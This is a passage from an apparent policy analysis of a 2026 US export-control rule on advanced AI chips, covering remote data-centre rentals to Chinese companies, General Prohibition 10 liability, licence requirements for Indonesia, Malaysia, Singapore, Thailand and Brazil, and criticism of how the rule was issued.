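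This creates a violation that can trigger GP10. If a Malaysian operator starts renting 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai in January 2027 without a licence, it has made an unlawful transfer. Anyone who knows this, including the customer in Shanghai, cannot legally repair, finance or use the chips.

BIS treats services that were already running differently. A data centre that was supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, which is by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The operator can continue until then. (A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.)

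BIS has not made clear whether an operator that misses the February deadline commits a violation. The word "must" suggests that it does, but the consequence BIS describes is a limit on the operator's future supply of chips, not a fine for continuing the service. An operator whose use of the chips has not changed can also argue that it has made no new transfer. If that argument is correct, GP10 does not apply to its existing machines, although the operator may struggle to buy replacements. A bank or repair firm would still be wise to ask the operator for its licence.

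The status of chips installed before November 2026 is even more contentious. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. In explaining the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence is already needed to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau.

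The word "for" matters because BIS could argue that a data centre buying chips to rent to a Chinese customer is buying them for that customer, the real end user. The sale would then have needed a licence under the old headquarters requirement. If nobody obtained one, GP10 would apply to the chips today.

Lawyers for the operators have several good replies. The 2009 and 2014 opinions led companies to believe that renting computing power was outside the EAR. BIS would have had little need to write section 744.24 or define a threshold if the existing rules already covered ordinary rentals. BIS also gives existing services 90 days to apply for a licence and appears to let operators continue them, which would be odd if every hour of use violated GP10.

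BIS could answer that its opinions concerned the service and did not decide who the end user was when a supplier shipped the chips. The outcome would then depend largely on who really bought the servers, as with Speedmatrix's arrangement with Apex. If a Chinese company bought them under a Malaysian company's name, GP10 liability could well follow. BIS's argument is weak against a data centre that bought chips for its own business and rented some of them to a Chinese customer for a few months.

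| Chips and service | Is there a violation for GP10 to attach to? |
|---|---|
| Lawfully bought in 2025 and rented to many customers, some of them Chinese | Probably not |
| Bought in 2025 in a Malaysian company's name, but controlled by a Chinese company | Probably, if no licence covered the sale |
| Rented to a Chinese company since 2025, with no licence after 17 February 2027 | Disputed |
| First rented to a Chinese company above the threshold in 2027, without a licence | Yes |

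An operator unsure which row describes its data centre may hesitate to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, because the answer could require it to switch off most of its machines.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's other main part, besides its foundry provisions, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

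The exemption for American-owned buyers depends on reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. It does not extend to the data centre control, so an American cloud company still needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer from abroad. The two requirements apply as follows to new H100s for a data centre in Johor:

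| Owner and main customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| American owner, American customer | No, if the supplier reports the delivery | No |
| American owner, 1,000 chips for a Chinese customer | No, if the supplier reports the delivery | Yes |
| Malaysian owner, Malaysian customer | Yes | No |
| Malaysian owner, 1,000 chips for a Chinese customer | Yes | Yes |

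The exemption may not protect the foreign data centres of a Chinese-owned company in California. If RiCloud AI opened one in Thailand, the company might count as American for the country rule but still need a licence because its parent is in Shenzhen.

### Country licences compared with listing

A country licence requirement applies even to companies BIS has never heard of, such as Company-1 in the Supermicro case. Under the new rule, before the first server reached the company, somebody would have had to apply for a licence, name the end user and explain where the machines would go. A false answer could have led to prosecution. BIS would also have seen the company's orders growing, and could have attached conditions to the licence, such as inspections. Changing the company's name or registering another company would not have avoided the requirement.

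Country licences also make GP10 easier to apply. A repair firm in Kuala Lumpur previously had little reason to suspect a Malaysian customer merely for lacking an American licence, because most such customers didn't need one. For chips delivered since 19 November, the firm can ask a non-American owner for the licence, and it has strong reason to suspect a violation if the owner cannot produce one. Older chips remain a problem, because the owner can truthfully say that no licence was needed when they arrived, and the firm may have no easy way to check the delivery date.

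BIS has also tried to enlist the governments of these countries. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. These threats could persuade a government to inspect a data centre that BIS cannot enter on its own authority. An Entity List entry, by contrast, puts pressure on one company, and the host government may not care much what happens to that company.

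The rules mainly burden buyers who have done nothing wrong. A Malaysian bank that wants 16 advanced chips to detect fraud now needs a licence, because the country rule has no threshold like the data centre control's. A larger operator may already have a building and an electricity contract when it applies. If these cost $2 million a month, a six-month wait for a decision costs it $12 million before it has any customers. Its American competitor next door can receive the same chips without waiting. Faisal reports that Nvidia halted AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, so some buyers may face delays even if BIS would approve their applications.

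BIS will have to process these applications with the same limited staff it needs for enforcement. If it hurries, it may approve a well-prepared front company, and the licence would make the purchase look legitimate. Delays would give customers another reason to consider Huawei, as Malaysia was already doing.

The choice of countries is easier to defend for Southeast Asia than for Brazil. The Florida, Texas, Singapore and Supermicro cases all involved routes or declared buyers in Southeast Asia, but none involved Brazil. BIS may have unpublished evidence from investigations. C4ADS also found restricted chips passing through India and Vietnam. The November rule restored a licence requirement for Country Group D:1, which includes Vietnam, but BIS did not add India. A smuggler who loses a buyer in Malaysia could look for one in India. The Commerce Secretary could then add India to the rule, but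 imposing controls on a large friendly country is much harder diplomatically than listing a reseller.

BIS has also drawn criticism for the way it made the rule. It issued all 132 pages without advance notice or public comment, which the 2018 Act allows. The American Action Forum, a policy research group cited by Johnson, says agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's licensing staff will have to answer questions about a text that other departments drafted, though outside drafting does not by itself make the rule invalid.

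BIS had some reason to act quickly, because several months' notice of the country licences would have let buyers in Southeast Asia stockpile chips. That reason is weaker for the data centre control. BIS could have imposed the country licences at once while consulting operators about how to measure computing power across linked sites.

A small-order exemption would remove much of the burden on ordinary buyers. If BIS let each non-American company in the five countries import up to 1 million TPP a year, or 63 H100s, the bank could buy its 16 chips without a licence. A smuggler would need more than a dozen companies to collect 1,000 chips in a year, and monthly reports like those for American buyers would show BIS a group of new companies all ordering just under the limit. The larger data centres would still need licences, but BIS could shorten their wait by vetting an operator once and approving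 its orders for a year up to a fixed quantity, on condition that it reported its large customers and let inspectors in.
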